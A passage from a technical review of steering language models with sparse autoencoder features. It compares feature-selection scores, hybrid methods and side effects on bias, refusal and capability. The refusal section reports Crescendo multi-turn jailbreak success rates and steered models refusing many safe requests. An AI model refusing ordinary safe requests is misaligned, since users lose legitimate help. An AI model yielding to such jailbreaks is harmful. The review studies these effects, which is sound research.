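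Another possible reason is that the output score doesn't depend on the feature's name. It measures whether a feature promotes the tokens on its own list, even if those tokens are unrelated to the concept a user asks for. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. Of 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, 29% promoted the same concept that activated them. Another 64% had different but related meanings, such as a feature that responds to tourism and promotes place names like "Malibu". The remaining 7% had no clear connection, such as a feature that responds to the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst". If a benchmark uses this feature to steer text towards progress, the steering will fail even if the feature's output score is high.

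Liu and colleagues then had a language model use these descriptions to judge which features would steer towards their named concepts. Selecting features this way did 23% better than using no filter on the same measure. However, it takes much more compute than the output score, which needs one short pass through the model, while the agent used about 760,000 tokens per feature.

### Interpretability and changes in confidence

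Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs whose features are easier to explain also steer better. They tested 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a version of the detection score, and steering with the *AxBench* procedure on 100 concepts per SAE.

Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or more. These separate figures are uncertain because each level of sparsity had only 15 SAEs.

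The interpretability of a single feature was a poor predictor of how well it steered text. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of features lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and by 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a different criterion, Δ Token Confidence, which measures how much strengthening a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. Let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

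C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

ΔC = C with the feature strengthened − C without it

A higher C means less confidence, despite the name. With k = 1, the setting that worked best, C depends only on the most likely token. If strengthening a feature raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and ΔC is −1.39. If it instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. The researchers look for large changes in either direction.

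This measure doesn't use the logit lens, so it can detect features whose effects the output score misses, such as "primary" producing "school". But it is even further removed from the requested concept, because it ignores which tokens become more likely. The steering scores after selection were as follows:

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
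| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score. This figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the unfiltered score, averaged over three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, their method raised the unfiltered score by 146.28% and using the output score raised it by 74.87%, a gap of 71.41 percentage points. Dividing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score on the three models.

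The selection procedure probably also inflates these scores. For each SAE, the researchers formed several groups from the ranking, such as the first one to five features at either end, tested how well each group steered, and kept the best. This would raise the score of even a random ranking. Suppose one feature in ten scores 1.3 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.13. If we shuffle the features, take the first one to five from either end, and keep the best group, that group's expected average is above 0.4. The actual effect may be smaller because real scores are less extreme, but running the same search on a shuffled ranking would be a useful control. The search may also help explain why the output score worked here on Gemma 2 2B when Liu and colleagues found no gain, though the two studies also used different layers and SAEs.

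After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering performance among the features that steer best. The drop could also be a result of how the two scores were calculated. Each SAE's steering score now came from a small group of features, which makes it noisier and pulls any correlation towards zero. The interpretability score was still an average over features that the selection had mostly excluded.

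The wording of the feature descriptions may partly explain why interpretability and steering scores differ. A vague description is hard to use for predicting activations but easy for a judge to find in a text, which would by itself weaken the link between the two scores. One of the researchers' examples of a feature that steers well but is hard to explain has the description "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". It scored 1.32 for steering, and its sample text is about The Body Shop planning to open a branch, but almost any sentence contains words related to actions. A feature for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0, but pi is hard to fit into most answers.

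### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the idea of choosing features by what activates them, but replaced the automatic descriptions with Stack Exchange tags. They used 11 of the site's forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and treated each feature as a classifier for each tag. A feature flags a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The researchers tried shares from 5% to 95% and kept the one that gave the best match:

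match = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, FP the number of untagged posts it flags, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen set w as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts.

The adjustment can change which feature is chosen. Suppose 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A flags 50 of them and no other posts. Feature B flags 90 of them but also 50 other posts. B has the higher ordinary F1 (0.75 to 0.67), but A has the higher adjusted score (0.67 to 0.26). The adjustment favors features that are active throughout posts mainly about baseball over those that also respond to passing mentions.

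The researchers then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the average score was close to the one *AxBench* had published for LoRA. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone, so feature steering must fall short mainly in fluency and following the instruction. This fits the researchers' description of it as "controlled damage".

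Their examples show that successful steering can still produce odd text. With an alcohol feature strengthened, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned a score of 1.5. The judge also made mistakes. Steering with a feature matched to the ornithology tag produced a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

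The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark's concepts, while these features were tested on steering towards common topics with simple names. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, and LoRA might too. The method also needs labels, with at least 50 tagged posts per topic and the rest of the forum for contrast. It failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs. Still, the results suggest that Gemma's SAEs contain better steering directions than researchers had found by using the features' automatic names.

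### Why choosing by activations worked here

Jørgensen and Hansen's results seem to contradict the conclusion of Arad and colleagues that activations are a poor guide to which features steer well. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their procedure, performance fell only modestly. Their features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia names, so simpler names can't fully explain the advantage.

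*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) supports the first paper. It compared an activation-based score with the measured effect of small steering edits. Among directions chosen for their high scores, the score and the effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, so in the worst setting the score's sign predicted the effect's sign no better than chance.

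The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that the two groups used activations differently. The input score uses only the token where a feature's activation peaks, and the label-based selection in *AxBench* also used each text's highest activation. Both can favor features that detect a single word. Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to be active on a substantial share of a post's tokens. A detector for the word "primary" would almost never pass that test, while a feature for education might. A feature that stays active throughout a post is more likely to represent a topic that the model keeps using as it writes. This explanation would make the two papers compatible, but nobody has tested it directly.

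Jørgensen and Hansen's low threshold of 0.001 may also help explain why the output score contributed little. In Arad and colleagues' results, that threshold raised the score by only 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.03 at layer 31, and the large jump at layer 20 came at a threshold of 0.1. The output score would also have fewer bad features left to remove if matching to tags had already removed most of the single-word detectors.

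A dinosaur feature at layer 17 of Gemma 2 9B made the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel, and the answer scored 1.5. Yet layer 17 is in the first half of the model's 42 layers, where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. A user who searched only the late layers for features with high output scores could miss features like the dinosaur one.

### Training features that steer better

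Researchers can only select from the features an SAE learned during training, and the usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs with more accurate reconstructions were, if anything, slightly worse at steering, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between variance explained and the steering score. Some researchers have therefore changed how they train SAEs.

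Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the SAE's weights to the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all squared encoder and decoder weights)

Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder. It pulls every feature's encoder weights towards zero at each update, and training counteracts this only for features that help with reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, a feature that is rarely in the top k gets few of these opposing updates, so its weights can shrink until it dies. On the small model Pythia 70M, about 90% of the features died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384.

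The surviving features were much more repeatable, with the share that recurred across three random seeds rising from less than 2% to about 35%. To test steering, Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live features from an ordinary SAE and 300 from a penalised one, then used each feature that had a valid description to steer the model on three prompts. A judge model counted 6.3% of the attempts as successful for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one.

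The penalised SAE's success rate is double the ordinary one's only if features without valid descriptions are left out. All 300 ordinary features had valid descriptions, but 115 of the 300 penalised ones did not, so the researchers never steered with those 115. If they count as failures, the penalised SAE succeeded in 72 of 900 attempts (8%) and the ordinary one in 57 of 900 (6.3%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A user who picks features by their descriptions would see the doubled rate, but would have fewer features to choose from.

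The penalty may work mainly by making the dictionary smaller. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not train one for comparison. The greater overlap between seeds is also consistent with this explanation, since it is typical of smaller dictionaries.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead changes the training target, so that its SAEs learn to predict the next layer's feature activations. This ties each feature to what the model computes next as well as to the text it has just processed. The paper compares steering methods at strengths that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, so that no method can score better just by steering more strongly.

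## Combining features and refining supervised vectors

Even with better features, a single decoder direction is not enough to steer towards some concepts. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, wanted to steer Gemma 2 9B towards London, but their SAE with about 16,000 features had none that was active only on London. They combined three others, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. A larger dictionary may instead split one concept across several features.

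Strengthening one feature also changes others. Chalnev and colleagues measured this by having a model write text while they added a steering direction. They then ran the unmodified model on that text and compared its average feature activations with those for ordinary output. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a feature that activates on the month in dates such as "1st of January" made the model write the digits of years. Steering with a wedding feature raised that feature's average activation by 2.35 and that of a feature for wedding invitations and venues by 2.42. A user who wants text about weddings that leaves out invitations therefore can't get it by adjusting the strength of the wedding feature alone.

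Since late 2024, several groups have combined features or used a dictionary to refine a vector made from labelled examples. Combining can go wrong; for example, the sum of Hewitt's two directions steered towards an unrelated third task.

### Solving for a wanted effect

Chalnev and colleagues' own method, SAE-targeted steering, starts from the effect a user wants and works back to a vector. They measured the effects of 50,000 directions, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear function to the results:

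ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector of length 1, and ŷ is the predicted change in the average activation of every feature. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that points along column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, has the largest predicted effect on feature j. The constant b covers changes that occur whatever the direction, perhaps because any strong push makes the text less coherent. The steering vector for feature j is

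s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

where Mb is the direction whose predicted effects best match those general changes.

The formula has no term that limits changes to other features, but Chalnev and colleagues argue that their way of measuring effects limits them indirectly. They added each direction at the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on feature j is small and Mⱼ points less in that direction. When they instead solved for a vector that would raise feature j while changing all others as little as possible, the average steering score fell to a third.

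The method needs no labelled texts, only a person to choose the target feature. But researchers must generate text with thousands of directions for each layer they want to steer.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, replaced the single target feature with a list derived from labelled sentences. To steer towards love, for example, they wrote ten sentences that express it and ten that don't. They encoded both sets, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond mainly to the beginning-of-text token. They used the one to eight largest remaining differences as the wanted effect and computed the steering vector from it with Chalnev and colleagues' linear function.

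Both groups had the model continue the words "I think" towards nine targets, such as anger, praise and weddings. A judge model rated how well the text matched the target and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two ratings, each rescaled to a maximum of 1. Soo and colleagues report these averages, and the earlier paper's own figures for the first three methods are within 0.02 of them:

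| Method | Labelled sentences | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | No | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| DiffMean | Yes | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-targeted steering | No | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | Yes | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Without using labels, SAE-targeted steering achieved about two thirds of the total improvement over a single feature, which is the best evidence among the hybrids for label-free steering. However, some of the gain may come from the judge. Steering with the −Mb term alone raised the coherence ratings and filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may rate such text higher.

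Soo and colleagues also tuned the number of features for each target, a setting the other methods didn't have. Their method was best on eight of the nine targets with the smaller model but on only four with the larger one, where DiffMean was best on three.

The list can include features to weaken, but weakening features often made the results worse. For praise, most of the features to strengthen were closely related, covering encouragement, admiration and good wishes. The features to weaken ranged from crime to sarcasm and possessive pronouns, and suppressing such a varied set can remove patterns that ordinary text needs.

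### Denoising a difference of averages

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, compute a supervised vector from activations that they first denoise with an SAE. In the May 2025 version, they encode every labelled example and find the k features whose average activations differ most between the two classes. They set all other features to zero, decode each example, and compute DiffMean or a linear probe from the decoded vectors.

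Suppose an SAE has three features in a three-dimensional space. Their decoder directions are (1, 0, 0) for baseball, (0, 1, 0) for American topics and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for questions. The SAE encodes four labelled posts as follows and can rebuild them exactly:

| Post | Activation vector | Baseball | American | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About baseball | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| About baseball | (4.4, 3, 3.2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
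| Not about baseball | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not about baseball | (1.2, 1, 1.6) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average activation vector is (4.2, 3, 1.6) for the baseball posts and (0.6, 1, 0.8) for the others, so ordinary DiffMean gives (3.6, 2, 0.8). The average feature activations differ by 3 for baseball, 2 for American topics and 1 for questions. With k = 2, the method drops the question feature. The posts then decode to (4, 3, 0), (2, 3, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their DiffMean is (3, 2, 0).

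The original vector would have pushed the text slightly towards questions, only because one baseball post contained a strong question. Denoising removes that push but keeps the push towards American topics, because both baseball posts were more American than the others. Denoising can remove small, accidental differences, but removing a consistent difference unrelated to the concept still requires better comparison texts.

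With a real SAE, Zhao and colleagues add each example's reconstruction error back after decoding, so the steering vector retains any difference between the two classes' average errors, including any noise in that difference.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with six behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using 50 prompts for each. Ordinary DiffMean raised the share of answers showing the behavior by an average of 19.7 percentage points, and the denoised version raised it by 19.0 to 23.3 points, depending on k. At the best k, denoising produced about 11 more successes than ordinary DiffMean across the 300 prompts, which could be chance. For probes, denoising lowered the average increase at every k, from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3.

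Zhao and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion because they compare the best k for each behavior, apparently chosen on the same prompts they report results for. They also found that amplifying the dropped features generally made steering less successful. This shows that these features can harm steering, but not that they do much harm at their normal size.

### Why the vector itself should not go through the encoder

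Computing the DiffMean vector first and running only that through the SAE gives misleading results, though it would be simpler. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why.

An SAE is trained on complete activation vectors, which contain a large component that is present whatever the text. The encoder's biases learn to cancel this component. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks it, so when the encoder is applied to that vector, the biases alone make some features active.

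Mayne and colleagues computed a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature in its decomposition had an activation of 95.0, but the same feature had an activation of 89.1 when they encoded a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same in both cases. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't solve the problem, because it can't restore the missing component.

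The other fault is that an SAE's feature activations can't be negative, although a steering vector may need to weaken a feature. In the baseball example, the vector for steering away from baseball is (−3.6, −2, −0.8). Its correct description is −3, −2 and −1, but the encoder would return three zeros. This matters in practice because 51.2% of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts were more active on the set without the behavior.

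A negative component can even reappear as a different feature. In one case, a feature was strongly active on the prompts without the behavior, so the vector should have weakened it. Another feature, rarely active on either set of prompts, had a nearly opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The encoder set the first feature to zero and activated the second, which would have misled a reader about what the vector does. Faults like these may explain some of the misses when Shukla decomposed steering vectors into SAE features.

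Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the complete activations of both classes before subtracting. Denoising and Feature Guided Activation Additions both do this, so the encoder receives only ordinary activation vectors and the differences can be negative. SAE-targeted steering also avoids the problem, because it encodes activations from text that a steered model has written, never the steering vector itself. A drawback of encoding two classes is that the SAE makes errors on both.

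### Training the changes to the features

The methods so far calculate feature changes from averages or measured effects. In *SAE-SSV*, He, Jin and colleagues (2025) train these changes instead. To steer towards positive sentiment, they used 10,000 movie reviews that GPT-4o mini had written, half positive and half negative. They ranked features by the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them, and kept 128. They then used 50 linear classifiers to find which of these mattered most.

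The steering vector v has one entry for each chosen feature and starts as the difference between the class averages. Apart from weights on the terms, training lowers

L = ‖z + v − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + v − μ⁻‖² + L_LM + (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

Here z is the list of feature activations for a negative review, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages, and L_LM is a language-modeling loss that penalises poor text. Multiplying out the squares reduces the first two terms to a constant minus 2v·(μ⁺ − μ⁻). These terms therefore push v further along the difference between the averages, however far it has already gone. Only the remaining terms can limit this push or improve its direction.

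The results on Llama 3.1 8B fit this analysis:

| Vector | Positive text | Incoherent or irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Untrained | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained without L_LM | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Fully trained | 63.2% | 13.3% |

DiffMean on the ordinary activations reached 45.6% on the same task. Choosing good features therefore achieved little without training, though the untrained vector may also have been too weak. Because He and colleagues didn't train an ordinary steering vector with the same loss, the training could explain the whole advantage over DiffMean.

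The trained vector is at least partly readable. Its largest entry in magnitude, −6.76, weakens a feature for negative sentiment towards movie characters. An encoder cannot return negative values, but the decoder can use them. The third and fourth largest entries strengthen features for achievements in entertainment and for punctuation, which suggests that the vector also reflects how the training reviews were written. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the vector raised the share of positive text from 20.2% to 37.8%, but also the share of unusable text from 16.7% to 28.7%.

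Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, compute a new change for each text. They edit queries, the vectors that attention uses to determine which earlier tokens to read from, and train a separate SAE for each attention head. For every class of labelled examples, they average the feature activations to get a prototype, cₖ. In Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, the probability that a text with features z belongs to the target class T is

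P_T = e^(−‖z − c_T‖²) / (sum of e^(−‖z − cₖ‖²) over all classes)

The program changes z in small steps that raise log P_T, then decodes the result. Setting z equal to the prototype would be quicker, but the researchers found that it made the output less varied.

With only two classes, this method is similar to DiffMean. The gradient is 2(1 − P_T)(c_T − c_other), so every step has the same direction, the difference between the class averages, and only the length changes. A step taken when P_T is 0.1 is nine times as long as one taken when it is 0.9, so a text already close to the target changes less. With more classes, the direction also depends on the text.

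The 2026 paper runs the same optimisation on queries without an SAE, a control missing from *SAE-SSV*. The SAE seems to help slightly. In one test, the model had to give feedback on programming exercises at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o judged 25.4% of answers to be at the intended level with the SAE and 21.1% without it, while guessing would give 16.7%. In another test, the model had to find short, safe or long paths through a grid described in text, and the SAE raised success by at most 1.5 percentage points.

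### Several features chosen by success or similarity

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) labels the model's own answers as right or wrong, so it needs no pairs of contrasting texts. It correlates each feature's activation while the model answers with whether the answer is correct. It then takes the feature with the highest correlation in each layer and adds its decoder direction at that layer, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers. One variant then drops any feature that doesn't improve results on a separate set of questions.

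On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5%, almost the same as fine-tuning the model's weights. Of the answers that steering changed, 21% became wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. But DiffMean reached 55.1%, so the SAE added little accuracy here. Stable results required about 4,000 graded answers, far more than the 144 examples per concept in *AxBench*.

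Much of the improvement may come from the model giving answers in the right form. In one run, steering reached 56.3%, but restricting the unsteered model to the letters A to D gave 55.4%. Cho and colleagues reply that accuracy was still 55.1% on average after they removed the features for punctuation and code. This is good evidence that those features don't explain the whole effect, but features for medicine or mathematics could also make the model more likely to answer in the right form.

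When they steered with random features as a control, accuracy fell to 6.3%. They describe this as comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The random features must have stopped the model from giving usable answers most of the time. The control shows how much damage badly chosen features can do, but it is a very easy baseline to beat.

The method failed on mathematical word problems. Adding one feature per layer lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, and results varied widely between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a solution need different steering, which a fixed set of additions can't provide.

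Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, improve methods that score features on two labelled sets of text and add the highest-scoring ones together. They found that adding more features often stopped helping and sometimes made steering worse. They suggest this happens because feature splitting leaves some useful features with lower scores than unrelated ones.

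They therefore go down the ranking and, for each feature, also take its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity from a pool of reasonably high-scoring candidates. They stop when they have as many features in total as before. A neighbor's strength is its usual value multiplied by its similarity to the closest high-scoring feature, so a neighbor with a usual strength of 2 and a similarity of 0.3 gets a strength of 0.6.

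Liu and colleagues applied this to four scoring methods and three tasks on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations, typically by a little over one percentage point and at most by 4.5. On Gemma 3 12B, they rose in 11 of 12 combinations.

The neighbors only partly support the explanation. In the task of making text less toxic, a feature for anger had a sensible neighbor for profanity, with a similarity of 0.20. But a feature for differing values in relationships had a neighbor for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44, so the weighting reduces this apparently unrelated neighbor less than the related one. The feature names could be wrong, but similar directions don't reliably identify the pieces of a split concept.

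### The dictionary as a coordinate system

Most of these methods need labels, so they give up the main attraction of SAE steering:

| Method | Labels | Features that the user or program selects |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-targeted steering | None, but a person chooses the target | Usually 1 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | Sentences with and without the concept | 1 to 8 |
| Denoising, on Llama 3.1 8B | Examples with and without the behavior | 1,000 to 10,000 |
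| SAE-SSV | Texts from two classes | Up to 128 |
| CorrSteer | Right and wrong answers | Up to 1 per layer |
| Gradient steps on sparse features | Texts from each class | No selection |
| Neighbor-integrated selection | Texts from two classes | 100 or more |

In the methods that use labels, the SAE rewrites the model's activations as feature activations, and the labels determine which features to change and by how much. A dictionary with far more directions than the activations have dimensions can usually describe any steering vector, so working with features doesn't by itself rule out bad vectors. It can help because a useful change may need only a few features, which leaves less to estimate from the labels.

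Whether this improves steering depends on the model and task. Liu and colleagues give a fairly direct comparison of DiffMean on ordinary activations and a version that keeps only the features with the largest differences. On Llama 2 7B, before they added any neighbors, selecting features raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 67.9% to 80.8%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose only from 70.8% to 73.8%. In another task, which tested whether Gemma would follow the intended source when its knowledge conflicted with the prompt, selecting features lowered the success rate from 60.3% to 58.5%.

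DiffMean is also a weak baseline, and the main comparisons in these papers leave out stronger supervised methods, such as ReFT-r1 and the preference-trained vectors of Wu and colleagues. An SAE can sometimes make better use of labelled examples than DiffMean does, but nobody has shown that it improves on the strongest supervised vectors.

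## Steering whole behaviours and its side effects

Most steering tests check whether the text mentions a topic, such as weddings or the Eiffel Tower. Controlling behavior, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests or gives biased answers, would be more valuable but needs more precision. Someone who wants text about weddings may not mind an extra mention of invitations, but a model steered slightly too far towards refusal will also refuse ordinary questions.

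Goyal and Daumé sort the side effects by asking whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behavior closely related to the target, and whether it still preserves that related behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For instance, strengthening refusal could make a model worse at arithmetic or make it refuse safe requests that only sound dangerous.

### Social bias

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion, instead of selected examples, to measure the effects of steering. The researchers chose 29 features for social bias and political ideology from Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE, based on the texts that activated them, and added each one at steering factors from −20 to 20.

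At steering factors between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal for every feature tested, but outside that range it fell sharply. Within the range, some features had the intended effect. Steering with the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature at a factor of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test, but it lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%.

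Other features had surprising effects within the same range. Moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, though one might expect awareness of bias to lower it. It also had a larger, unintended effect on the age bias score, which rose by 13%. Anthropic points out that the feature's name describes the texts that activate it, which don't necessarily show in which direction the feature will change the answers.

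The political features also affected answers on other subjects. Strengthening a feature for anti-abortion views raised Claude's share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and its share of anti-immigration answers by about 22. A feature for immigration itself changed the anti-immigration share by only 4 points. A better dictionary might not prevent this, because if the model has learned that people with one opinion often hold the other, strengthening even a perfect feature for the first could make it express both.

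Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutral. But a model that picked answers at random would also score 50%, so this result alone can't distinguish balance from confusion. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, which examines activation steering against social bias, also shows that overall scores can be misleading. In fine-tuned models, they didn't show that steering mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes.

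In preliminary experiments on the abortion and immigration questions, Anthropic found that prompting was about as effective and as specific as feature steering. It didn't compare either with supervised steering vectors. The study therefore gave little support to the claim that SAE features are a more precise tool, though it covered only 29 features out of millions.

### Refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. The researchers then clamped candidates' activations to 12 on 250 other prompts and kept the feature that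 raised refusals most consistently.

One refusal was enough to produce a short list, but choosing from it required prompts that someone had already labelled safe or unsafe. The main tests used Wild Guard, which includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and Crescendo, which leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

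| Method | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | Crescendo attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

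The system prompt contained an instruction for the model to consider safety before responding. Attention steering made some of the model's attention heads put more weight on that prompt.

Clamping the feature to 10 greatly increased refusals of harmful requests, but also of safe ones. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the Wild Guard rates applied, the steered model would refuse about 32 more harmful requests and about 3,400 more safe ones. Most real requests look less suspicious than Wild Guard's safe prompts, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of safe requests in practice, but safe requests also far outnumber harmful ones.

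The loss of ability is more surprising, because the MMLU and GSM8K questions are safe and the researchers found no refusals among the answers. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than the other options. Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so at a clamp value of 12 the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The system prompt barely lowered these scores and was the best defence against Crescendo, but the model refused fewer of Wild Guard's harmful requests with it than with the clamped feature. On XSTest, whose safe questions include "How can I kill a Python process?", the model refused 22% of safe questions without any intervention, 36% with the feature clamped to 10, and 55% with the system prompt. Prompting therefore preserved ability better, but neither method was better at distinguishing safe requests from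 harmful ones in every test.

O'Brien and colleagues first suspected that refusal was entangled with the model's general abilities, so they tried strengthening a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. This could lower the scores even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the problem lies in feature steering in general, but don't claim to know the mechanism. Steering with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B led to the same trade-off. Refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests rose from 60% to 80%, while the MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%.

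### Where the damage comes from

Losing the reconstruction error can't explain these losses, because both methods keep it. O'Brien and colleagues add the error back after they clamp the feature, and Anthropic describes its edit as adding a direction to the original activation vector, which still contains the error. The damage must come from the direction, the size of the change, or both. A large enough addition in any direction shrinks the original content when the next block rescales the vector. If the direction overlaps with those of other concepts, the addition also changes those concepts, even at a lower strength.

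Anthropic's results show signs of both effects. All 29 features began to damage MMLU scores at about the same steering factor, as one would expect if the size of the change mattered most. The effects on age bias and immigration appeared below that point, so excessive strength probably doesn't explain them. But Anthropic also steered the tokens of the question, so some of the effects could come from changes in how the model processes the question rather than how it answers.

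Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 made Phi-3 Mini refuse 5 more harmful requests in every hundred, but lowered its MMLU score by 23 percentage points. Clamping at 10 would therefore have avoided much of the damage seen at 12. The cause of the 10-point loss at a clamp of 10 is less clear. The comparison with the philosophy feature shows that strengthening features other than refusal can also do harm, but the harm could still depend on the feature. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much damage any change of that size causes.

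Steering with supervised refusal vectors, like steering with SAE features, can reduce general performance, according to earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues cite. One remedy for both is to steer only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as suspicious, so that most safe requests would go through an unaltered model. This makes the side effects less frequent but doesn't make the steering direction more precise, and it depends on labels again if the classifier was trained on labelled prompts.

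### Output language

The language of a text is easier to check than its safety or fairness, and there is plenty of text for finding language features. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each feature by subtracting its average activation on the other five languages from its activation on the target language. They then steered with high-scoring features, using the score as the steering strength.

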